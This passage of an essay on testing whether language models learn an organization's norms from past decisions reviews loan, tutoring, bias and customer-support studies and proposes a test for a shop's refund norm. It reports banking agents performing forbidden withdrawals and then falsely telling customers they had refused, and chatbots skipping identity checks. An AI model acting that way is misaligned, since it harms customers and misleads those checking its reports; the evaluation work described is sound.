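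| Model | Accuracy | Loans judged good | Cosine, no guidance | Cosine, told the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48.8% | 37.5% | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.3% | 68.0% | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.2% | 50.5% | −0.25 | −0.06 |

Here models with similar accuracy made very different decisions. DeepSeek rejected nearly everyone and GPT-5.4-mini accepted two-thirds, yet their accuracy differed by only four points, because half the loans were bad and a lender who refused every applicant would be right half the time. A regression on the 20 features predicted each model's own judgements very well, so each was applying a consistent policy rather than guessing, but that policy differed from the one in the data. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) similarly shows that, in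 consumer-style choices, people and models can agree on what to choose and still respond differently to features such as price.

Describing the policy barely helped, and Weller and Barkett discuss several possible reasons. The description might leave out tacit knowledge. The models might be resisting a discriminatory policy, or be unable to adopt any unfamiliar policy. The task might also be too hard for them.

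According to the corrected documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the labels that Weller and Barkett treat as a bank's past decisions record whether borrowers complied with their contracts. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the bank had granted all of them. A regression on these labels therefore estimates which features predicted repayment, and we can't learn from it how the bank's staff weighed an application. The documentation also reports "severe errors in the coding information" in the widely used version of the data. If the models' profiles contained those errors, the models were judging borrowers from false descriptions, which might explain some of their poor accuracy.

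So the German results aren't evidence that models fail to learn a bank's norms, but they do show that the models responded selectively when told to follow a certain weighting. The share of weight they gave to the borrower's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share for the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on being a foreign worker fell in four models and didn't change in the fifth, and the weight on a feature that combines sex and marital status stayed about the same.

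Weller and Barkett suggest that the models know gender and nationality shouldn't decide who gets a loan. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Gender and nationality had about as much weight in the data as housing or property, and the description would have emphasized any feature with a modest weight less than the strongest ones. To test their explanation, we would need to know whether the models also ignored housing.

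The models' explanations did not indicate which factors influenced their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although in the regressions it had little effect on the models' decisions.

### What a model found in 320 lessons

Before running a regression, someone has to list the features, and much of what experts do is hard to list. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk, Gupta and Yang had a language model both identify the features and do the analysis. They used online maths lessons with children in grades one to five. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's actual reply, and the reply an expert teacher said they would have given instead.

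The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges, as many as would fit in its prompt, and had it write out the steps an expert goes through before replying. They also had it write one version without seeing any exchanges and another based on the exchanges but limited to three steps. They compared these versions with a three-step account from an earlier study, which had interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide.

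They then tested each set of steps as guidance, first for GPT-4o and then for people. GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 new exchanges. Separately, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and scored its own replies for sounding human as well. These are the differences in the average score:

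| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| The experts' own account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from exchanges | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from exchanges | 0.72 | −0.09 |

A model using the steps that GPT-4o wrote freely from the exchanges scored about a quarter of a point higher, on a ten-point scale, than one using the experts' account. For novices the difference was half a point, and those who had read GPT-4o's steps scored about as well as the experts. These differences are modest, but the guidance took novices only a few minutes to read.

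Cho and colleagues regard this as support for Polanyi, because the experts' behaviour contained more than they could put into words. But the experts' account was also much harder to use than GPT-4o's. Its second step is "Determine the Strategy", followed by a menu of options from "Explain a concept" to "Encourage the student", with no guidance on when to choose each one. GPT-4o's second step is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which a beginner can do at once. An editor might have turned the same interviews into better guidance, so the study hasn't shown that experts can't explain what they do.

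### Caring, natural or useful

Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learned how experts decide, not just their style. Their scores for usefulness, caring and sounding human allow a partial check of this claim, because usefulness is closer to a teacher's judgement, while the other two are mostly matters of manner.

| GPT-4o's steps from exchanges, compared with | Usefulness | Caring | Sounding human |
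|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' own account | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.12 |
| Generic teaching tips, first set | +0.40 | −0.31 | lower |
| Generic teaching tips, second set | +0.60 | −0.23 | no clear difference |

About three-quarters of the gain over the experts' account came from caring and sounding human, and the gain in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, for novices, the new steps closed the gap in caring by 0.82 points more than the experts' account did, but usefulness didn't differ significantly. Around 60% of the novices' replies began with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% with steps that GPT-4o wrote without the exchanges. An organization could get the same kind of improvement by telling its staff to use courteous phrases.

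The comparison with generic tips, however, suggests that GPT-4o's steps did contain something about teaching maths beyond general good manners. The researchers took the generic tips from two university pages on how to correct students in any subject. Replies based on these tips were at least as kind in tone as those based on GPT-4o's steps, but clearly less useful. The researchers also adapted tips for writing tutors by replacing words like "writing" with "problem-solving", but the resulting replies still scored worse overall than those based on GPT-4o's steps.

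It's less clear that this extra usefulness came from the experts in the file. The generic tips weren't about maths, so the advantage might come from what GPT-4o had already learned about teaching the subject. The steps it wrote without seeing any exchanges are a better comparison. Steps from the exchanges scored 0.28 points higher overall, but that score mixes usefulness with tone. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steps from the exchanges were no longer significantly better than steps written without them. A capable model may already have learned most of what experienced maths teachers do, as some models seem to have learned human-rights law.

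Cho and colleagues also argue from a learning curve. They varied the number of exchanges from one to 320. With one to three, GPT-4o's later replies scored near or below the experts' and varied a good deal. With many, they stayed above the experts' score and stopped improving. The researchers reason that a model copying style wouldn't need so many examples. *Catch Me If You Can?* gives this some support, since its imitations of a writer were hardly better with ten samples than with two. But a model might also need several exchanges to learn that experts nearly always begin with encouragement. Because two-thirds of the score measures manner, its rise can't show whether the model learned more than style. A curve for usefulness alone would be better evidence.

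GPT-4o's scoring is also weaker for usefulness than for caring. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody tested whether the replies helped children learn more.

Every exchange paired a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake, which showed GPT-4o what the expert would have changed. Most organizations' files have only the final letter. Limiting the guidance to three steps made it worse. The method also requires a capable enough model. With Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, the steps drawn from the exchanges were no better than no guidance and worse than the experts' own account.

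In the main experiment, the model that wrote the replies had the written steps but not the exchanges themselves. The study therefore supports using a model to turn examples into rules that people can read and correct. A manager could cross out "refund any sum under 50 pounds" in a list of steps, but she could not do so if the model inferred the rule from her letters without writing it down.

### Asking around the office

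Some knowledge is never written down, so another approach is to have a model question the staff. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*. The agent starts with the names of a data table and its columns, and has to find out what the columns mean. It questions junior employees first. After each question, it updates its description, criticizes the result, and decides whether to continue or move on to someone a colleague has mentioned.

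The researchers ran 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees. In each one, a single specialist knew everything about the table, and parts of this knowledge had spread through the company like an infection. The agent's final description mentioned every column in 94.9% of runs and an average of about 77% of the columns in the rest. The agent often wrote these descriptions without meeting the specialist, by combining what several other people partly knew. In the largest companies, it reached the specialist in only 14% of runs.

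This is a promising way to collect scattered facts, but it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge. GPT-4o mini simulated all the employees, and each employee's prompt contained its share of the facts as text. In Collins's terms, the knowledge was at most relational, because the employees could have stated all of it when asked. The 94.9% also measures only whether the description mentioned each column. When the agent could compare its final description with the original, its average rating of its own work fell from 7.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Zuin and colleagues had begun a trial with real employees at Kunumi, the company that funded the work, but reported only that documentation seemed to be improving.

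Real employees forget, guess, and protect themselves. They can also explain things that aren't in any file, such as why the shop once paid a customer it should have refused under its own rule.

### What the file leaves out

Files record what an organization did and often omit the alternatives. The German bank's loan data are an extreme case, since they contain nobody the bank turned away. Files also omit people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulated hiring records affected by both this self-censorship and discrimination.

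Written records also tend to omit the options that staff considered and rejected. Suppose the shop's staff first considered offering a customer a repair, then realized that she needed the item the next day and refunded her instead. Her letter mentions only the refund, so a reader can't tell that the shop usually prefers repairs or why this case was different.

Informal exceptions are missing from the file too, and staff may show the most judgement in making them. A clerk gives a regular customer ten pounds from the till. A manager lets an elderly man return something months late and tells everyone not to make a habit of it. Neither produces a letter. If a few exceptions get into the file, they look like ordinary decisions, and a model may treat them as precedents.

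Even when a file records an assessment beside each decision, the assessment may not be the reason for the decision. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and also decided whether to grant them disability benefits. The ratings had no statistically significant relationship to the decisions, and language models doing the same task showed the same lack of connection. A reader of the experts' forms would naturally assume that the ratings explained the decisions, and would learn a rule the experts had not followed.

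Records also go out of date. Chen and Zhang point out that a community's norms change as new members join, and that members often don't write those norms down. A store of old decisions will contain norms from different years, and a regression on the whole store would average them into a policy the organization never had.

### Practices the organization would disown

The most serious difficulty is that a model that learns accurately from past decisions can also learn their bias. In the 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in a medical journal, describes how he studied the selection panel's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.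 Two lecturers later reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex.

The program reproduced the panel's decision policy without adding bias of its own, so it would have scored very well on the measures in this section. But the panel's practice conflicted with the law, and surely with the values the school would have claimed. A model that reproduces a habit its organization would reject hasn't learned the norm, however closely its decisions match the records. Anyone measuring a match must first decide whether the target is past practice, stated policy or the law.

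In-context examples can transmit this kind of bias. *DecodingTrust* (2023) asked GPT models to predict from census records whether people had high incomes. The researchers varied how strongly high income was linked to being male in the prompt's 32 examples. The models' predictions became less fair as that link grew stronger, even though the test cases had no such link.

This seems to conflict with the German credit experiment, where models didn't give more weight to sex or foreign status after reading a policy that relied on them. Differences in the models and tasks could explain this. It may also be that a written policy makes the use of a sensitive feature obvious, so a model trained to avoid discrimination can recognize and ignore it, while a set of thirty-two examples contains no stated rule about men and women. If this is right, examples are a riskier way than written rules to teach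 a model an organization's past practices, because they can pass on a practice the model would reject if it were stated. No one has yet compared the two with the same model and the same records.

Models also have their own biases, which may differ from those in the file. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that 29 models tended to favour female and Black job applicants and to penalize disabled ones, though the penalty was much smaller than in experiments with human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, reports that the direction of hiring bias reversed between older and newer models. Examples that a company balances to offset one model's bias may therefore make the next model more biased.

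Choosing balanced examples is the usual remedy, but it may help less than early studies suggested. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of using the examples in a prompt to make a model's predictions fairer, including showing equal numbers of each group and outcome. They found that earlier studies had used test sets with the same artificial balance, which made the predictions look much fairer than they were on realistic data. Conventional statistical methods trained on all the records were fairer and more accurate. The main language model tested was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, but stronger models didn't reverse the result.

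Before putting old decisions in a prompt, an organization can check them for such patterns by estimating the decision policy they reflect. This works only if the records include the sensitive feature or the analyst can add it. The application form at St George's didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The customer's name on every refund letter could be used in the same way.

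## How to test for norm uptake

A shop can run a small version of these experiments with its own letters and model. The six steps below all use the refund case, and all figures for the shop are invented.

### Step 1: write down the norm and its rivals

The manager first writes the norm in one sentence: the shop pays when its own advice caused the loss, whatever the sum. She then lists rules that a reader might wrongly infer from the letters, such as "refund small sums and refuse large ones" and "refund everyone". Her staff should add to the list, because they may notice a pattern she missed, for example that every customer who got a refund had complained within a week.

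Next she checks whether the staff share the norm. She drafts 80 complaints, mostly ones where the rules give different answers, and five members of staff each decide all of them alone, without knowing which answer she has in mind. The annotators in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* worked under the same restriction and saw the requests in random order.

Raw agreement can mislead when one decision is very common. Two clerks who each grant nine refunds in ten at random will agree on 82% of complaints. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

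κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two clerks agreed on 90% of complaints, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Suppose all five staff members agree on 62 of the 80 complaints. The manager can build her test from these, so that it measures more than her own taste. But the staff may have reached the same answers for different reasons, so she should also ask each person for a reason after they have decided.

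### When the staff disagree

The staff disagreed on the other 18 complaints, splitting four to one on 10 of them and three to two on 8. On these complaints, even a model that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen member of staff only 71% of the time.

Some of these disagreements are about details the norm leaves open, such as whether a shrug counts as advice. The manager can settle those, add her ruling to the written norm and move the complaints into the test. But if the staff disagree about whether a shop should pay for its mistakes at all, there is no single norm to test for, and scoring the model against the majority's answers would hide that.

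A model could also refer disputed complaints to a person, and the manager can count how often it does so. Referring 12 of the 18 disputed complaints and 3 of the 60 agreed ones would be sensible, but a simple percentage of correct answers would not show this.

The answer key should stay open to revision. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, recall Kripke's solution to his puzzle, in which a new use of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. They point out that a benchmark is only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If a model's reply makes the staff doubt their answer, they should decide the complaint again, preferably with a colleague who doesn't know which answer the model gave.

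### Step 2: build the discriminating cases

The manager keeps 60 of the agreed complaints. In 30, a customer lost a small sum through his own mistake, so the norm is to refuse. In the other 30, a customer lost a large sum by following the shop's bad advice, so the norm is to pay.

Before showing the 60 test cases to any model, she works out what each rival rule would score. "Refund small sums" would get none right. "Refund everyone" would get 30 right, all in one half, so she should report the two halves separately. Li and colleagues ran a similar check for NormGym, using a planning program that ignored the norms. It completed every task but broke the norm every time, so a newcomer couldn't pass just by being good at navigation.

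She should also keep these cases separate from ordinary ones. Suppose she tested the model on 100 complaints in the proportions the shop receives, 95 ordinary and 5 discriminating. A model that copies the letters would pass all 95 and fail all 5, for a score of 95%.

It helps to write the complaints in pairs that differ only in who was at fault. Otherwise customers with a good claim may also sound angrier, and the model may respond to the anger instead. The wording and the sums of money should vary from pair to pair.

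Testers need to fix the pass mark before the test and run each complaint several times. Yao and colleagues selected 65 close calls because DeepSeek approved each one in 25–75% of four trial decisions. Over 34 further decisions, only 24 of the 65 stayed in that range. Four runs evidently give a poor idea of how a model treats a particular complaint.

A pass rules out only the rival explanations the testers listed. For example, if every complaint about bad advice happens to name a member of staff, a model that pays whenever a complaint contains a name will also pass.

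### How many cases are enough

If a model fails a share *p* of such cases, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Discriminating cases, all passed | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

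So a model with no failures in 60 discriminating cases could still get about one in 20 wrong. The two halves have only 30 cases each, so the failure rate on refusals alone could be as high as 10%. To lower that limit to 5% for each kind of complaint, the manager would need 59 cases of each. A single failure in 60 raises the overall limit from 5% to about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the discriminating complaints the shop will get. Sixty rewordings of one complaint are worth little more than one case. Running the same complaint five times measures how consistent the model is but doesn't add cases.

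### Step 3: cross the voice with the decision

The shop's original eight letters all grant small refunds, so a model could reason sensibly from them and still fail the test. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) measured how much this kind of ambiguity matters. In one task, the examples paired companies with people associated with them, such as founders. Models did better with pairs that pointed to one rule than with pairs that fitted several, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

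The manager therefore prepares a second set of eight letters. Four grant refunds for bad advice, and four refuse them to customers who made their own mistakes. Both groups include small and large sums. If the model fails with the old set and passes with the new one, the old letters caused the failure.

She then makes four versions of the new set. The letters are in the house voice or a neutral voice, and their decisions are right or reversed. A reversed set refuses the customers who got bad advice and pays the others. The model answers all 60 discriminating complaints with each version. Here are the results for two invented models, as counts out of 60:

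| Example letters | Model A: house voice | Model A: right decision | Model B: house voice | Model B: right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House voice, right decisions | 56 | 53 | 57 | 31 |
| Neutral voice, right decisions | 13 | 52 | 11 | 30 |
| House voice, reversed decisions | 55 | 21 | 56 | 30 |
| Neutral voice, reversed decisions | 12 | 20 | 12 | 29 |

Both models pick up the voice. When the examples use the house voice, Model A writes 43 more letters in that voice and Model B writes 45 more, averaged over the two kinds of decision. Someone who judged only the tone of the letters in the top row would prefer Model B. But only Model A picks up the decisions. It gets 32 more answers right with correct examples than with reversed ones, while Model B pays nearly everyone whatever the examples show.

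Model A's low scores in the bottom two rows are a good sign at this stage. It had no written rule, so the reversed letters were its only evidence about this shop. Following them shows that it learned from the link between facts and decisions. A model that followed the norm in all four rows would probably have had that norm before it saw the letters.

The design rules out the possibility that the voice alone produced the right decisions. It doesn't show that Model A learned the reason, because a model could get the same results by matching each complaint to the most similar letter, if the match was good enough.

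The neutral letters need care because a rewrite can change the facts along with the tone. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in more and less confident language, with instructions listing what had to stay the same. To check that the style had changed, they counted hedging expressions and found 0.8 per thousand words in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. They also used software to check that the content had not changed.

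The cautious versions scored lowest for factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. The score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed hedging and boosting expressions, so the software was partly measuring style instead of facts. With only eight letters, the manager can get a better check by asking a colleague to read both versions of each letter without being told which is which. The colleague writes down the decision, the sum and the reason, which should be the same in both versions.

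### Scoring tone and decision separately

Organizations will often want to use a language model to score the replies, but such judges can reward the wrong thing. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewritten papers to six language models acting as reviewers, the models systematically favored the confident versions.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a company whose automatic judge scored its customer agent on intent, brand voice and personalization. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed. It had no category for broken safeguards, so it labeled some of them "brand voice" and missed others.

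*GAUGE* (2026) separates the two questions by using two judges. One checks whether a retail agent followed policy and is instructed to give a low score to "a polite agent that skipped authentication". The other rates how the conversation felt to an ordinary customer and sees only what the customer would have seen. The shop can do the same for its letters, with one scorer for house voice and another for the decision.

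The decision scorer should not see the model's reason. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judges' verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion, even though the answer stayed the same. A letter giving a £30 refund "because our advice was wrong" could easily sway a scorer who doesn't reread the complaint.

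If the model can make payments, the manager should check the payment record as well as the letter. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), banking agents sometimes carried out a forbidden withdrawal from a credit agreement and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. In one set-up, where the model wrote its list of actions and its message in a single reply, 41.3% of the violations involved such a false statement. Anyone scoring only the final message would have recorded these as correct refusals. The customer's follow-up question was scripted and assumed a refusal. This may have prompted some of the denials, but the forbidden withdrawals still took place.

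An automatic judge's labels also need to be checked against people's. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge labelled 159 of 207 items as policy violations. Two of the researchers labelled the same items and agreed with only 38 of those 159. They also found 4 violations that the judge missed. The manager could have staff score 100 replies, half that the judge flagged and half that it passed, because any violations it missed will be among the replies it passed.

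### Step 4: run the controls

The controls use the same 60 complaints and change what the prompt contains. These are Model A's invented results:

| Prompt | Right decisions out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No rule and no examples | 34 |
| Written rule only | 57 |
| Examples only | 53 |
| Rule and examples | 58 |
| Rule and reversed examples | 46 |
| Examples with shuffled decisions | 35 |
| Examples with code words for decisions | 49 |
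| Examples with an irrelevant shared habit | 51 |

**The no-examples control** shows whether the model already held the norm. Model A gets 34 right without the letters, so they account for 19 of its 53 right answers. If it had scored 52 without them, its pass in step 3 would still have been real, but the letters would have contributed almost nothing to it. The shop might be happy with that, as long as it doesn't expect the same letters to work on the next model. If a system searches a file for old letters, it should still run the search in this control and find nothing, in case the search itself affects the answer. Yao and colleagues did this in one of their controls.

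A gain of 19 could be luck, so the manager should compare the two runs complaint by complaint. Suppose the examples corrected 22 wrong answers and made 3 right ones wrong. If the examples had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

**Written rule only.** Model A's score of 57 shows that it can apply the norm once someone states it. If it had scored 35 here, a poor result with examples would be weak evidence about learning from examples, because the model couldn't have followed the norm even when told the rule. The rule adds 23 right answers and the examples alone add 19, which is a good result. But the rule is one sentence long, so the manager may reasonably decide to just write it down.

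**Rule and examples.** The difference between 57 and 58 is too small to mean anything. If the score had fallen, that would have been a reason to use the letters only for tone, since correctly decided past cases made some strong models worse in the approval experiments. Reversing the letters while keeping the written rule tests how much harm a few wrong decisions in the file would do. Model A drops from 58 to 46, and in this test following the letters is plainly a failure. In Yao and colleagues' study, on requests that people had judged, DeepSeek's agreement with those people rose by 20.5 points when the recorded decisions matched their answer and fell by 18.6 when the decisions contradicted it.

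**Shuffled decisions.** The manager keeps the eight complaints and randomly reassigns the four refunds and four refusals among them. If the score doesn't fall, the model wasn't using the link between a complaint and its decision. Model A's score falls to 35, close to its score without examples. One shuffle isn't enough with so few letters, because 34 of the 70 possible assignments leave more or fewer than half the decisions correct. She should use several of the 36 that leave exactly four correct.

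**Code words.** The letters now end in "Route A" or "Route B" instead of a refund or a refusal, and nothing else in the prompt explains the codes, so a model can beat guessing only by using the examples. This remapped control rules out the possibility that the model ignored the letters and gave the answer it would have given without them. It doesn't rule out help from prior knowledge, because a model that already associates bad advice with compensation can more easily infer what separates the two routes.

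*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) used shuffled and remapped labels to test models that sort pictures into four categories. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, got 94% right with no examples but only 43% after one correctly labelled example, whose label it repeated in 83% of its answers. A larger model in the same family learned arbitrary labels well, rising from 32% to 80% with 16 examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% with four ordinary examples but could still learn arbitrary labels. Staying accurate when given examples and learning from them are therefore different abilities, and an organization should test for both.

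Rostami's "copy rate", the share of answers that match the most recent example, is also easy to measure for refunds. The manager runs the test once with a refund as the last example letter and once with a refusal, and the decisions shouldn't change between the two runs.

**A shared habit.** All eight letters now share a habit unrelated to the norm, such as ending with a gardening tip. This borrows the distractor test from NormGym. If the model's replies also include a tip, it is harmlessly copying style. A more demanding version puts the shared feature in the complaints. Every refunded customer in the examples paid by card, and the model is then tested on card payers who made their own mistakes. Model A's 51 suggests that the habit the manager chose interferes little, but it doesn't show whether other habits would.

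### Step 5: ask for the rule and compare it with the decisions

The manager should collect all the decisions before asking for any reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its predictions may change them.

She then shows Model A the letters and asks what rule they follow. Its answer is that the shop pays if its advice caused the loss and the customer complained promptly. In the test, 12 of the 30 customers who got bad advice had complained late, so they would not be paid under this rule. But Model A paid 10 of the 12. The promptness condition in its stated rule apparently has little effect on its decisions.

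If it had refused all 12, the stated rule would have revealed a rival that nobody at the shop had listed. She has to look at the decisions to find out.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's stated reasons reveal about its decisions. A second model sees one case and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar case. It does this with and without the first model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

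gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a colleague could predict 70% of Model A's decisions without seeing its reasons and 79% after seeing them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health, business and ethics, Mayne and colleagues found that stated reasons were useful on average, with gains of 11–37%. A model's own reasons were also more useful than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues, however, that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any separate access to how it reached that answer.

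Even on the more favourable evidence, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A shop that reads a single letter can't tell whether the reason it gives is similarly misleading. It is better to use stated reasons to suggest new test cases than to decide whether the model has passed.

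### Step 6: repeat the test when anything changes

The procedure uses 12 prompts, including the one with the original eight letters. Running each prompt five times on each of 60 complaints produces 3,600 replies. Generating them takes little computing, but staff will need some time to check a sample.

A new model needs a new test, as Yao and colleagues recommend, but a full repeat isn't always necessary. A shorter test could cover three conditions: the prompt the shop uses, the written rule alone, and no examples. This takes 900 replies and would show whether the new model still follows the norm and whether it still needs the letters.

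The shop should also repeat the test when it changes the software around the model. *The Harness Is the Model* found that changing this software affected how well a model complied with banking rules, and that the effect was larger for some models than for others. Some of the complaints should be new each time. If the manager keeps adjusting her prompt until the model passes the same 60, passing becomes weaker evidence that it will handle the next customer's complaint well.

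Testing a model on short, separate complaints doesn't show how it will behave in much longer ones, however many it is tested on. Barman and colleagues tested models on addition, where the rule stays the same as the numbers get longer. The models were almost perfect on numbers of the length they had trained on, but failed abruptly on longer ones. Several remedies, including stating the rule explicitly, didn't prevent this. A shop shouldn't expect the same collapse with a refund norm, since applying one isn't like adding long numbers, but it has no evidence against a collapse until it tests longer exchanges.

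The manager can reuse her 60 complaints for this. In one run, each customer who is refused a refund argues, mentions a bad review and asks for an exception. In another, the complaint arrives thirtieth in a queue, after several refunds that the shop did owe. Small agents broke rules more often after a legitimate exception earlier in the queue, so a model that refuses all 30 undeserving customers when it handles them separately could still refund some of them late in a queue.

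## Deployed systems and the risks of style without the norm

The shop's manager wrote the test complaints herself, but once the model is deployed, customers write the complaints and act on its replies. Evidence about this stage is messier than the experimental evidence because companies rarely publish their prompts. It includes two large field studies of customer support, an audit of real chatbot conversations and several well-documented mistakes.

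### Suggestions learned from the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. An AI assistant suggested replies during each chat, and agents could send, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

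The system's developer fine-tuned GPT-3 rather than using few-shot prompting. It trained the model on a large set of support conversations labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave more weight to conversations by top performers. The model therefore learned from labelled failures as well as successes, while the shop's eight letters include no refusals and don't show how things turned out.

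Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. Agents who had two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no assistant.

It is hard to tell whether weaker agents learned the best agents' judgement or their manner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that top agents ask more questions before proposing a solution, which is a matter of judgement. But the assistant had also learned that phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" are associated with good outcomes. After the assistant was introduced, low-skilled agents wrote more like high-skilled ones, with the cosine similarity of their text rising from 0.55 to 0.61. This measure mixes wording with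 content, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. Most of the overall gain came from speed; the share of problems solved rose by just 1.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Technical failures sometimes switched the assistant off, so the researchers could check what agents had learned for themselves. Chats during these outages were still 15–25% shorter than before the agents had the assistant. The reduction grew over the months, and it appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. The researchers also had no data on whether these chats solved the customer's problem, and agents could have become faster without giving correct answers.

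A second study separates manner from results more clearly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with customer service agents who handled returns, refunds and similar requests on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Alibaba randomly gave some of them an assistant, again a trained one, that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Customers got faster service and gave higher ratings, but the share who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, perhaps because the assistant disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

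Customers can evidently like a service better even if it resolves no more of their problems. Counting repeat contacts would still miss some wrong decisions, such as a £30 refund that the shop didn't owe.

### Several rules in one request

In both field studies, a person checked each suggestion before sending it. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that answer customers directly, focusing on requests that fall under several rules. For example, a company might allow its chatbot to give nutrition facts but forbid personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch option, the chatbot should give the facts and withhold the advice.

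In their main experiment, a simulation called COPAL, the researchers invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them and put each company's full policy in the prompt. Nine models answered 900 requests and made errors in 33.1% of their replies, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models also answered versions of the requests that involved only one rule, and made errors in 2–4% of those.

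The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the 33.1% is not an estimate of how often company chatbots fail. When they had a model write requests from the policy text without their method, the two models they tested made errors only 4% of the time. But the automatic judge missed 30% of the errors that people found in a sample of replies, so the real failure rate on the hard requests was probably higher than 33.1%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

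The failures were usually one-sided. A model either provided what one rule allowed without withholding what another forbade, or refused everything. A common error was giving out information before a required check, such as confirming the customer's identity. In one case, a passenger's spouse asked for a refund, and the model went ahead instead of requiring a check and passing the request to staff.

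Liu, Hu and colleagues also had people label 1,000 real exchanges from the chatbots of an unnamed company:

| Rules that applied | Exchanges | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

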